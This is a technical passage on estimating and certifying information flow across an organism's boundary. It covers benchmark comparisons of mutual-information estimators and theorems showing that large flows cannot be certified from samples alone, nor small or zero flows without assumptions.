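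Franzese and colleagues ran MINDE on these tasks with 100,000 training samples, ten times as many as in the original benchmark. MINDE-C came within 0.1 nats of the true value on 35 of the 40 tasks. MINE came second, with 24. MINDE also passed all three of Song and Ermon's consistency tests on handwritten digits, which no critic-based estimator had done. But Franzese and colleagues first compressed the images with another network and took the results for critic-based estimators from Song and Ermon's paper, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the estimator from that of the compression.

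### The benchmark of Foresti and colleagues

In July 2026, Foresti and colleagues published a broader comparison. They tested two nearest-neighbour methods (the Kraskov estimator and a weighted version of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator) and three critics (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE). The only density-based method was MINDE, in two versions: MINDE-C, and MINDE-J, which adds noise to both variables. They did not test normalizing flows, the difference of entropies or InfoBridge. They found that no method was best in every case. This finding is more credible because two of MINDE's developers, Franzese and Michiardi, took part in the study.

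Some of the tests start from simple distributions with known mutual information and distort the variables with reversible transformations. Others pair real images and control what the two images share. For example, if two images always show the same digit but are otherwise unrelated, their mutual information is the entropy of the digit, ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

In one experiment, every coordinate added 2 nats of information, and each estimator had 100,000 training samples. The table gives the average estimates in nats. The variables are normal in every column except the last, where they have the same dependence but uniform distributions.

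| Coordinates in X and in Y | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Kraskov | MINDE-C | MINDE-C, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 | 7.25 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 31.00 | 22.61 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 99.58 | 50.08 |

InfoNCE stopped at 6.24 nats, its ceiling for a batch of 512. The Kraskov estimate rose to about 9 nats with eight coordinates, then fell although the true value kept rising. Only the density-based estimators, and sometimes the weighted nearest-neighbour estimator, rose with the true value. The weighted nearest-neighbour estimates varied widely, averaging 24.98 nats with a standard deviation of about 30 at 16 normal coordinates. MINDE-J was also unreliable at times, giving 288 nats instead of 128 on a long-tailed distribution with 64 coordinates.

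The ranking reverses for small amounts of information and few coordinates. On normal variables with one to three coordinates and 10,000 samples, the average error at a true value of 1 nat was 0.01 for the Kraskov estimator, 0.02 for MINE and InfoNCE, 0.11 for MINDE-C and 0.61 for MINDE-J. At 10 nats, MINDE-J had the smallest error (1.94), while the Kraskov estimator and the critics were off by 3.8 nats or more. When the true value was zero, MINDE-C was usually off by less than 0.1 nats, but on the long-tailed distribution its error was 1.77 nats, enough to make a sealed boundary appear to leak severely.

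MINDE also needs the most data. The next table is for normal variables with four coordinates each and a true value of 8 nats.

| Training samples | MINE | Kraskov | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.22 | 3.35 | 360.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.71 | 5.16 | 28.90 |
| 10,000 | 6.76 | 6.55 | 8.12 |
| 100,000 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 |

On small samples, the Kraskov estimates were too low and the MINDE-C estimates were far too high. A large gap between the two on the same recording would therefore be a warning that there is too little data. Agreement would be weaker evidence that there is enough data, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

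### Images

The experiments with images resemble a leaking boundary more closely, because they combine many coordinates with little shared information. When raw images of digits shared only the digit, the true value was 2.3 nats, and the errors were 0.40 for MINE and 0.51 for MINDE-C. When the images shared a brightness level instead, the true value was 5 nats, and the errors were 2.30 for MINE and 0.93 for MINDE-C. The nearest-neighbour estimators and InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit.

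The critics failed completely on the raw pixels of small colour photographs. Foresti and colleagues then used another network to compress each photograph to a list of features. With 16 features, the Kraskov estimator was off by at most 0.01 nats and the critics by at most 0.03, while MINDE-C was off by 0.07 to 0.23. With 512 features, the critics were still within 0.05 nats, the nearest-neighbour estimators ran out of time, and MINDE broke down numerically. Foresti and colleagues explain that a density-based method has to learn everything about the data, including what the two variables don't share, whereas a critic can ignore what they don't share.

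Compression worked well here because the photographs shared only their class, and the features preserved it. An analyst studying an organism doesn't know in advance which details of the environment carry information across its boundary, and may discard those details when compressing the data.

All these tests concern ordinary mutual information, so the rankings may change when V, A and P are known variables. Density-based methods simply take them as extra inputs. The Kraskov estimator's excellent results with 16 features don't carry over to a conditional version, whose estimates shrink towards zero as the known variables gain coordinates.

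### What makes the problem hard for every family

Foresti and colleagues name four barriers that affect more than one type of estimator. One is that, without assumptions about the distribution, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Without such assumptions, an estimate from N samples can't exceed ln N, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 samples. MINDE-C's estimate of 99.58 nats is far above this limit, so it must rely on the assumption that the scores are smooth enough for a network to learn.

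They prove that if the scores are smooth, the number of samples MINDE-C needs grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates of the variable that receives the noise. The conditioning variable affects this number only through the size of the network and the range of the data. This suits infiltration, because the noise can be added to the next viscera and active boundary while the much larger environment serves as an input. But the smoothness assumption can fail. The score of a uniform distribution breaks off at its edges, and this alone accounts for the drop from 99.58 to 50.08 nats in the last row of the first table. Strong dependence also makes scores steep, because the next state lies in a very narrow range once the environment is known.

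Diffusion-based estimates are also sensitive to small amounts of noise. A diffusion model can't learn the score at a noise level of zero, so it starts at a small level t₀ and misses the information that noise up to that level destroys. In the linear-Gaussian example, starting at t₀ = 0.01, which equals the variance of the system's own noise, reduces the estimate from 0.35 to ½ ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.20 nats. The loss is larger when the variables are nearly identical. Two normal variables of variance 1 with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10.0 nats, but adding noise with a thousandth of their variance to both leaves 3.1. Starting closer to zero recovers more of the information but requires more samples.

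Numerical precision matters in the same cases. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information I is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). When I is large, a small error in ρ causes an error in I about e^(2I) times as large. If ρ is known only to within 10⁻⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary neural network arithmetic, estimates become unreliable at around 6.6 nats. A flow of half a bit is safe because the error is multiplied by only 1.4.

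The last barrier, intrinsic variance, can affect small flows as well. Mutual information is an average over moments, and a few rare moments may contribute most of it. Suppose a boundary is sealed 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% the environment sets the next state to one of 1,000 equally likely values that never occur otherwise. Each ordinary moment contributes 0.01 nats and each rare one contributes 11.5, so the average flow is 0.125 nats. A recording of 100 independent moments has a 37% chance of containing no rare ones. Even if an analyst knew the exact contribution of every moment, they would need about 13,000 moments to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 0.01 nats.

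Foresti and colleagues tested a distribution of this kind, in which X and Y are sometimes stuck in one fixed state and otherwise copy a shared signal. When the true mutual information was 3 nats, MINDE-C was off by 0.29, the Kraskov estimator by 0.63 and the critics by about 1.

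## Why a large flow cannot be certified from samples alone

McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a minimum above about 28 nats from 100,000 samples unless it assumes something about the distribution. MINDE-C's estimate of almost 100 nats from the same number of samples was below the true value, but it could not have served as a guaranteed minimum without such an assumption.

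### The theorem

Let B be any distribution-free lower bound on I(X;Y), computed from N independent samples and valid at 99% confidence. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 0.96.

This theorem covers every possible estimator, unlike the ceiling on InfoNCE and the sample-size theorem for the Kraskov estimator, which each concern only one. Accepting less confidence hardly helps. By the same proof, a rule that is valid only 80% of the time still gives a value at or below the theorem's ceiling with probability at least 0.77.

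### The proof for KL divergence

The proof relies on the fact that a sample can't rule out rare events. McAllester and Stratos first illustrate this with the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which MINE maximises. Suppose a critic f scores 20 for each of 1,000 true pairs and 0 for each of 1,000 random pairs. The bound computed from the sample is then 20 nats. A type of random pair with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If such pairs exist and also score 20, the average of e^f over random pairs is at least e²⁰/1,000, and the exact bound is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A guaranteed bound has to allow for such pairs even when none appear in the sample.

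The general proof concerns the KL divergence D(p‖q). It assumes that the analyst knows p exactly and has N samples from q. Let B be a lower bound on D(p‖q) that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ for every p and q.

1. Mix a small share of p into q: q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. Every outcome has at least 1/N as much probability under q̃ as under p. The ratio p/q̃ is therefore never more than N, so D(p‖q̃) ≤ ln N.
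3. To sample from q̃, draw from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. All N draws come from q with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2 and approaches 37% as N grows.
4. B must be valid for q̃ too, so it exceeds ln N in at most a fraction δ of data sets from q̃.
5. At least a quarter of the data sets from q̃ come entirely from q. If B exceeded ln N in more than 4δ of data sets from q, it would exceed ln N in more than δ of those from q̃, which step 4 rules out.

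So B is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the true divergence is.

For example, suppose q spreads its probability evenly over 2⁵⁰ outcomes and p always produces one of them. The divergence is 50 bits, and a million draws from q will almost certainly not include that outcome. But if q gave the outcome a probability of one in a million, a million draws would still miss it 37% of the time, and the divergence would be only 19.9 bits.

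The ln N ceiling for mutual information doesn't quite follow from the theorem about KL divergence, even though mutual information is a KL divergence. For mutual information, p is the joint distribution and q pairs its values at random, so p determines q. The mixture q̃ is generally not a random pairing of p's values, so a method that only measures mutual information need not be valid for it. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) nevertheless derives the ceiling directly from a version of the theorem with samples from both distributions. McAllester and Stratos call the direct application awkward and give a second proof, which uses entropy.

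### The proof for entropy

If X and Y are discrete, H(X|Y) is never negative, so

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≤ H(X).

A valid lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a valid lower bound on the entropy of X. If nobody can certify a large entropy, nobody can certify a large mutual information either.

Entropy doesn't depend on what the outcomes are called, so the proof considers bounds computed only from how many outcomes occurred once, how many twice, and so on. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) gives an early example of such data. In two years in the Malay peninsula, the naturalist Corbet saw 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would add.

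Let B be a lower bound on entropy that is valid with probability at least 1 − δ, and let k be a whole number, to be chosen later. If the true distribution has fewer than 2kN² outcomes, its entropy is below ln(2kN²), and so is any valid bound. Otherwise the proof goes as follows:

1. List the outcomes from the most to the least probable, and leave the first kN² unchanged. Each remaining outcome has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), because at least kN² others are as probable.
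2. Replace all the remaining outcomes with kN² equally likely ones that have the same total probability. The altered distribution has 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
3. N samples contain fewer than N²/2 pairs. The chance that any of the rare outcomes occurs twice is therefore at most about 1/(2k), under either distribution.
4. If no rare outcome repeats, both distributions produce the same kind of counts: the common outcomes occur as usual, and each rare outcome in the sample occurs once.
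5. B is at most ln(2kN²) with probability at least 1 − δ under the altered distribution. Allowing for repeats under both distributions, the same holds under the true one with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k.

With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, this probability is 0.96 and the ceiling is 2 ln N + ln 68, or about 2 ln N + 4.2. The theorem rounds the constant up to 5.

Differential entropy can be negative, so the proof doesn't cover continuous variables directly. The ceiling still applies to them, because their mutual information is the least upper bound of the values obtained by binning them.

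### From entropy to infiltration

McAllester and Stratos do not discuss conditional mutual information. What follows is a derivation from their argument, not a result in their paper. For discrete variables,

infiltration = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P) − H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) ≤ H(V′, A′ | V, A, P) ≤ H(V′, A′).

A valid lower bound on infiltration is therefore a valid lower bound on the entropy of the next viscera and active boundary. By the same argument, a lower bound on exfiltration is a lower bound on H(P′, E′).

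In a recording of an organism, the values also have meaning. An analyst can see that two temperatures are close, or that the viscera copy the environment, and a lower bound could make use of this as well as the counts. A simpler construction covers such bounds too:

1. Draw N² complete records of V, A, P, E, V′ and A′ from the true distribution. Imagine a world in which only these records can occur, all with equal probability.
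2. In that world the next state has at most N² possible values, so the infiltration is at most ln N², or 2 ln N.
3. N draws from the imagined world contain fewer than N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in N² chance of being the same record drawn twice. The chance of any repeat is therefore less than a half.
4. Without a repeat, the N draws are exactly like N samples from the true distribution.
5. A bound that is valid at 99% confidence exceeds 2 ln N in at most 1% of data sets from the imagined world. At least half of these data sets have no repeat, so the bound exceeds 2 ln N in at most 2% of data sets from the true distribution.

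The result is a ceiling of 2 ln N with probability at least 0.98, slightly stricter than the published one.

If V, A and P are continuous, the ceiling is much lower. No two records in the imagined world then have the same V, A and P, so these values determine the next state and the infiltration is zero. A lower bound that is valid for every distribution must therefore be zero or less in at least 98% of data sets, however large the true infiltration is.

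For ordinary mutual information, by contrast, the ceiling can't be lowered much further. Suppose X is a long random serial number and Y is a copy of it. An analyst with N samples reports 2 ln N − 5 nats if X and Y match in every sample and no number repeats, and otherwise reports zero. For N of at least 1,000, this rule is valid at 99% confidence for every distribution, because N samples contain about N²/2 pairs, so if no number repeats, two unrelated records probably match with a probability of no more than about 100/N². With a million samples, the analyst can certify about 33 bits, whereas a ceiling of ln N would allow only 20. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with half the mutual information rather than all of it.

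### What a million samples can certify

Suppose that V, A and P take only a few values, and that 100 switches inside an organism each copy a different switch in the environment. The environment's switches are independent and equally likely to be on or off. Each copy is wrong 11% of the time, so it carries half a bit, and the total infiltration is 50 bits. With a million samples, the published ceiling on what can be certified is 2 ln 10⁶ + 5 = 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, so no method can reliably certify the whole flow from samples alone.

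| Samples | Ceiling, nats | Ceiling, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 47 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67 |
| 1 trillion | 60.3 | 87 |

Raising the ceiling to 50 bits takes about 2.8 million samples. With 200 leaks instead of 100, the flow is 100 bits, and raising the ceiling to match takes a minimum of about 92 trillion samples, which would take 2,900 years to collect at 1,000 samples per second. Even that many samples would only make a certificate possible, since most methods guarantee much less than the ceiling allows.

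Certifying each leak separately and adding up the results gives a valid lower bound on the total if the environment's switches are independent. A million samples are plenty to measure half a bit between two switches. But if the environment's switches always agree, the environment contains only 1 bit, so the infiltration can't exceed 1 bit, yet the separate leaks still add up to 50. To use the sum, the analyst has to know that all 100 switches are jointly independent. The samples can't establish this, because if they could, the sum would guarantee nearly 50 bits, which is above the ceiling on what samples can certify.

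An analyst can still prove that a boundary leaks despite the theorem. A certified flow of 5 bits is enough to reject a container that must be sealed. Comparing two containers that both leak heavily is harder. With a million samples, guaranteed lower bounds can't distinguish a flow of 60 bits from one of 600.

### Assumptions that remove the limit

Each proof replaces the true distribution with an artificial one, so it fails if the analyst has reason to rule out the artificial one. Suppose the analyst knows that X and Y are single numbers with a joint normal distribution. Then their correlation ρ determines the mutual information, which is almost exactly artanh ρ − ln 2 when it is large. The artanh of the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 3), whatever ρ is. With 103 samples and a true value of 20 nats, a lower bound at 99% confidence is typically about 19.8 nats.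 Without assuming normality, the ceiling for 103 samples is 14.3 nats.

Knowing the possible values of the variables also helps, provided there are few of them. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula for a sufficient number of samples when X has M_x possible values and Y has M_y:

n = (2/ε²) ln((2^(M_x M_y) − 2)/α), rounded up.

Here 1 − α is the confidence level and ε limits the total difference between the true and observed frequencies. The width of the interval determines ε. By this formula, an interval of ±0.1 nats at 99% confidence requires about 145,000 samples for two binary variables, and about 88 billion if X and Y each consist of ten binary variables.

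Valiant and Valiant gave a method that estimates the entropy of a distribution with at most S possible outcomes to within any fixed error, using a number of samples proportional to S/ln S. The method uses linear programming to find a distribution that would produce counts like the observed ones, then computes that distribution's entropy. They also proved that no method can reduce the number of samples needed by more than a constant factor.

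This result is consistent with the ceiling. If N samples are enough for S outcomes, S is at most about N ln N, so the entropy is at most about ln N + ln ln N, up to a constant. For a million samples this is 16.4 nats, well below the ceiling of 32.6. An entropy of 50 bits requires at least 2⁵⁰ outcomes, for which S/ln S is about 32 trillion. McAllester and Stratos point out that small-support results don't help with variables such as images or articles, because nobody can collect as many samples as there are possible images. A detailed record of an organism's environment presents the same problem.

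*Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the assumption of a known number of outcomes with a weaker one, a known limit on the average of |ln p(X)|^α for some α greater than 1. From this limit and the data, an analyst can compute an error margin for the entropy of the observed frequencies. A limit h on the entropy alone is not enough, because for every sample size and every estimator, some distribution with entropy at most h produces an average error of at least a fixed fraction of h.

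This assumption doesn't make large flows certifiable, because the error shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows. For α = 2, the worst-case error falls only as 1/ln N, so halving it requires squaring the number of samples. For 2⁵⁰ equally likely outcomes, the average of (ln p)² is 1,201. With a million samples, Cohen and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the average error is at most about 174 nats, five times the entropy.

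Knowing the distribution of one variable helps much more. In *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) interpret the theorem as applying only when the distributions of X and Y are both unknown, and they develop bounds for cases where at least one is known. An experimenter who sets the environment at random knows one of these distributions.

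A recent extension asks what remains uncertain when the analyst also knows the relevant probabilities. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average of ln(p₀/p₁) over samples from a third distribution, p\*. Infiltration has this form if p₀ is the true distribution of the next state given V, A, P and E, and p₁ is its distribution without E. They prove that even if the analyst knows p₀ and p₁ exactly, a confidence interval from N samples has a width of at least

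(D(p₀‖p₁) + D(p₁‖p₀))/N

with probability at least 1 − 8δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level. If both divergences are 100 nats, the minimum width is 0.2 nats for 1,000 samples. Amalanshu and colleagues call this bound weak, and practical intervals may be much wider. But it is a far milder limit than a ceiling that grows with ln N.

A second theorem in the same paper puts the minimum width at D(p\*‖p₀) + D(p\*‖p₁) − 2 ln N. As stated, for known p₀ and p₁, the theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose p\* is a fair coin, and p₀ and p₁ are nearly certain of heads and tails respectively, so that ln(p₀/p₁) is 100 for heads and −100 for tails. For 1,000 tosses, the formula gives a minimum width of 85 nats, but the usual confidence interval for the frequency of heads leads to an interval only 21 nats wide, valid at 99% confidence for every coin.

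### Estimates without guarantees

The theorem applies only to estimators that are guaranteed to stay below the true value. An estimator without that guarantee can come close to a large true value. This is why McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies, although the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

An online explainer, *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N*, also recommends cross-entropy estimates, but gets the upper bound on entropy wrong. Rare events missing from the sample can raise the true entropy, but the explainer assumes they can only lower it, so it uses the entropy of the observed frequencies plus a small margin as the bound. If a million samples from 2⁵⁰ equally likely outcomes are all different, the observed frequencies have an entropy of 19.9 bits, while the true entropy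 is 50 bits. The valid upper bound is the log loss of a fixed model on fresh data, plus a margin that depends on the smallest probability the model can assign.

The main objection to estimates without guarantees is that nobody can check them on the data that matter. McAllester and Stratos estimate 120 bits between related news articles, far above the 39-bit ceiling for their 68,348 training pairs. Suppose a test could reliably detect when such an estimate is too high. Reporting the estimate when it passes and zero when it fails would give a valid lower bound for every distribution, so this procedure could hardly ever report 120 bits. Any test that uses only the samples must therefore either reject nearly every estimate this large or sometimes accept one that is too high.

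Indirect checks still have some value, but they don't show how well the method's models predict a real article. The estimates for shuffled articles were near zero, as they should be, but this only tests the method when there is almost no information to find. The method was also accurate on simulated normal variables with 106 nats of mutual information, though this only tests it on distributions that its models fit well.

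McAllester and Stratos acknowledge in their conclusion that they cannot exclude "superintelligent models" that would predict the data far better than any existing one. A certified lower bound on entropy would amount to a proof that no such model exists. For an organism, a better model could make an apparent leak disappear. Suppose the viscera contain a random key, and a pseudorandom generator uses it to compute the next action, a string of 1,000 bits. The environment happens to contain a copy of the string. The key determines the action, so the infiltration is zero. But a blind predictor that lacks the generator's rule can only treat the action as 1,000 fair coin flips, while a sighted predictor can read it from the environment, so their log losses differ by 1,000 bits. The difference would fall to zero only if someone discovered the rule and built it into the blind predictor.

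## Why a zero or small flow cannot be certified without assumptions

The ceiling of about 2 ln N applies to lower bounds, which show that a boundary leaks. To show that a boundary is intact, an analyst needs an upper bound on the flow. But if the variables can take an unlimited number of values, every distribution-free upper bound is infinite for nearly all data sets, regardless of sample size.

### Events too rare to appear in the sample

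Let U be an upper bound on infiltration that is valid at 99% confidence for every distribution. Take any true distribution, even that of a sealed boundary, and any number of bits F.

1. Imagine a world that behaves like the true one except in a small fraction ε of moments. In those moments the environment takes one of 2^m new, equally likely values, and the next viscera copy it.
2. The infiltration in the imagined world is at least εm bits. With m = F/ε, this is at least F bits.
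3. N samples from the imagined world contain no exceptional moment with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/N. They are then exactly like N samples from the true world.
4. U must be at least F in 99% of data sets from the imagined world. As ε shrinks, the same must hold for data sets from the true world.
5. F can be any number, so U is infinite in at least 99% of data sets.

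The argument works because a tiny change in probabilities can change an entropy by any amount. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) notes that, with infinitely many possible values, a small total variation distance between two distributions implies nothing about the difference in their entropies. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) reports the same failure for distributions that are close in KL divergence.

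### Finitely many values

Limiting the number of possible values also limits how much a rare event can add to the flow. Suppose the leak is never open in a million independent samples. An event with a probability of 3 in a million has a 5% chance of never appearing in that many samples, so at 95% confidence the leak could still be open in 3 steps out of a million. If it transmits a million bits each time, the average flow is 3 bits per step. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, which is a realistic amount for a computer.

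The limit is much tighter for a smaller system. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) uses a standard inequality for a variable with M possible values. Changing the variable's distribution by a small amount δ changes its entropy by at most δ log(M − 1) + h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. By a similar calculation, if the next viscera and active boundary can hold only 100 bits and the boundary is sealed except during the unseen event, that event adds at most 0.0004 bits per step.

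The figure of 3 in a million applies to one kind of event, named in advance. An analyst may instead want an upper limit on the probability of the most likely event among those that never occurred. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a limit that does not depend on the number of possible events, provided only one can happen at a time. For a million samples, a simple calculation of this kind gives about 14 in a million. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves that no limit fixed before seeing the data is valid if many events can happen at once, as when an organism has many separate channels that might open. With enough channels, some will stay closed throughout the recording by chance.

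Samples cannot certify that a flow is exactly zero, even when every variable is binary. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) proves that, under mild conditions, samples can verify a hypothesis only if it remains true under every sufficiently small change in the distribution. The hypothesis of zero flow fails this condition because an arbitrarily small change can make the flow positive. An analyst can at best hope to certify that the flow is below some threshold.

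In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) worked out how many samples are needed to certify a small flow when all variables have finitely many values. Their test distinguishes a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least ε, and may give either answer for values in between. If the test is reliable, the answer "zero" certifies a flow below ε. When each of the three variables has d possible values, the test needs about d^(7/4)/ε samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Learning the whole distribution would take at least on the order of d³ samples.

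For infiltration, the three variables are the next state (V′, A′), the environment E, and the present system and boundary (V, A, P). If each consists of ten switches and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 1.9 million samples. With twenty switches each, it gives about 340 billion. The required number is manageable for a small digital device but not for a detailed record of an organism.

### A leak with a secret trigger

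Suppose a container copies a million bits from the environment into the viscera whenever a 40-bit string in the environment matches a secret key, and is otherwise sealed. If the strings are random, each has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of matching, so a million samples have less than one chance in a million of including a match. At 1,000 strings per second, it would take about 100 years to have a 95% chance of observing a leak.

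The average flow is also less than a millionth of a bit per step, so an analyst who reports a tiny flow is right. But someone who knows the key can send it at every step, which makes the flow a million bits per step. The container is the same in both cases, but φ, the distribution over histories, is different, so an upper bound that is valid for random strings does not carry over to an environment that contains an adversary. Using Critch's maximum over time instead of an average doesn't solve this problem, because the flow at each step is itself an average over possible histories.

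### The theorem of Shah and Peters

Zero infiltration means that the next state is conditionally independent of the environment given V, A and P. A test of conditional independence, such as Runge's permutation test, rejects independence when the data suggest a leak. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it rejects independence when the boundary is sealed, and its power is the probability that it does so when there is a leak. If a powerful test does not reject independence, that is some evidence that the boundary is sealed.

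Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test of conditional independence has no power without further assumptions. If the test's false alarm rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a joint density, then its chance of raising an alarm is also at most 5% for every conditionally dependent distribution with a joint density, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. The test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

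The theorem also covers tests that use random numbers, and it still holds when all variables are restricted to a bounded range. It requires the conditioning variables, here V, A and P, to be continuous. If they take only a few values, the analyst can group the samples by value and run an ordinary independence test within each group. With continuous variables, no two samples have the same V, A and P, so this grouping fails, and guaranteed lower bounds on infiltration fall to zero for the same reason.

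A construction by Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Suppose that the perception P is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that V′ and E are each either low or high. Consider two worlds:

- In the leaky world, E is a fair coin flip unrelated to P, and V′ copies it. The infiltration is 1 bit.
- In the sealed world, the range of P is divided into very many narrow stripes, alternately low and high. V′ and E both take the value of the stripe that contains P. Once P is known, E adds nothing about V′, so the infiltration is zero.

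In both worlds V′ and E always agree, and they are low half the time. If there are far more stripes than pairs of samples, almost every sample falls in a different stripe, and the sequence of lows and highs looks random. Sutherland proves that, for any fixed test and sample size, the chance of an alarm becomes nearly the same in the sealed and leaky worlds as the stripes narrow. A test that raises an alarm in at most 5% of data sets from every sealed world therefore also raises one in at most 5% of data sets from the leaky world.

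An analyst who knew where the stripes were could tell the two worlds apart with a few samples, because V′ matches the stripe with probability 1 in the sealed world and ½ in the leaky one.

To prove the result for every dependent distribution, Shah and Peters hide one variable in the last digits of another. For example, if V′ is 0.7304 and P is 0.518203964417, appending the digits of V′ to P gives 0.5182039644177304. This changes P by less than a trillionth, but P now determines V′, so the environment provides no further information about V′ and the infiltration is zero. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise so that the variables still have a joint density. Because a test might be designed to check these digits, they consider many ways of hiding V′ and prove that the test fails for at least one of them.

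*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two variables are each made by adding independent normal noise of variance 1 to the thirtieth decimal digit of a third variable. The two have a correlation of 0.89, but they are independent given the third. Nobody would discover this conditional independence without knowing which digit to examine.

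### Tests that are valid only in the long run

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the uniform one the theorem requires. For each sealed distribution, the false alarm rate eventually falls to 5%, but the number of samples this takes depends on the distribution and may be very large. In other problems, accepting the weaker guarantee makes more detection possible. For example, the ordinary t-test for a zero mean satisfies it and eventually detects any nonzero mean, which no test with a uniform guarantee can do.

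Until 2026, it was not known whether such a test also exists for conditional independence. Györfi and Walk claimed to have found one in 2012, but Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, pointed out a gap in the proof. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, showed that no such test exists for finite-precision measurements without assumptions about the distribution. Sutherland removed the restriction to finite precision. For any test with the weaker guarantee, there are leaky distributions for which the chance of an alarm stays close to 5%, however many samples are collected.

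This result is milder than the theorem of Shah and Peters, because it doesn't rule out detecting many of the leaks. Sutherland constructs a test based on a measure Δ of conditional dependence, which is zero for a sealed boundary and at most 1. The analyst chooses a threshold δ, and with enough samples the chance of an alarm approaches

0.05 + 0.95 × min(1, Δ/δ).

With δ = 0.1, the test eventually detects every leak with Δ of at least 0.1, and raises an alarm 14.5% of the time when Δ is 0.01. Lowering δ gradually as data accumulate would let the test eventually detect every leak, but for some sealed boundary the false alarm rate would repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 100%. Even with δ fixed, the analyst doesn't know how many samples are enough, so the absence of an alarm at any particular sample size doesn't certify that the flow is zero or small.

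### Assuming that similar boundaries behave similarly

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the assumptions that researchers now use to get around the theorem. They assume a parametric model such as a linear-Gaussian model, smooth conditional distributions, a restriction on the shape of those distributions, or knowledge of one of those distributions.

Smoothness rules out stripes and hidden digits. Neykov and colleagues write X and Y for the two variables being tested and Z for the conditioning variable, and assume that the distribution of X changes gradually with Z:

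‖p(X | Z = z) − p(X | Z = z′)‖₁ ≤ L |z − z′|.

The left side is the total absolute difference between the two distributions. The same must hold for Y. The test divides the range of Z into bins, measures the dependence between X and Y within each bin, and adds up the results.

In a physical system, noise can justify this assumption. If the viscera respond to a perception only through a sensor with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the assumption holds for V′ with L of about 0.8/σ. It fails for many digital systems, because a program's next state can depend on the last bit of a number in memory.

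When Z is a single number and X and Y each take a fixed number of values, Neykov and colleagues found that the smallest detectable distance from conditional independence shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5), so halving it takes 5.7 times as many samples. If X and Y are also continuous, the rate depends on how smooth their joint density is. At the lowest whole-number smoothness, the rate is N^(−2/7), and halving the distance takes 11 times as many samples.

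These rates don't extend to a detailed boundary, because dividing each of 20 coordinates into ten bins makes 10²⁰ bins. A small distance from independence also doesn't guarantee a small flow. If a leak opens once in a thousand steps and then transmits a million bits, the distance is at most 0.002, but the average flow is at least 1,000 bits per step.

Boeken and colleagues require only one of the two conditional distributions to be equicontinuous, which limits how abruptly it can change with Z. They prove that, under this assumption, there is a test that controls false alarms and eventually detects every leak. For infiltration, it would be enough to know how abruptly the inside can respond to the boundary, and the environment could vary with V, A and P in any way. They call their test "in a precise sense, assumption-free" because the data can be used to test equicontinuity. The data can refute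 equicontinuity but cannot verify it with a controlled risk of error, because abruptly varying distributions lie arbitrarily close to every smooth one.

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a monotone relationship instead. This assumption might suit a cell that takes up more of a nutrient when more of its receptors are occupied, but not one that responds only when occupancy is in a middle range.

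### Relying on regression

Shah and Peters proposed a test, the generalised covariance measure, that replaces assumptions about whole distributions with assumptions about averages. For a single internal variable V′ and a single environmental variable E, the procedure is:

1. Predict V′ from V, A and P by any regression method, and record the errors.
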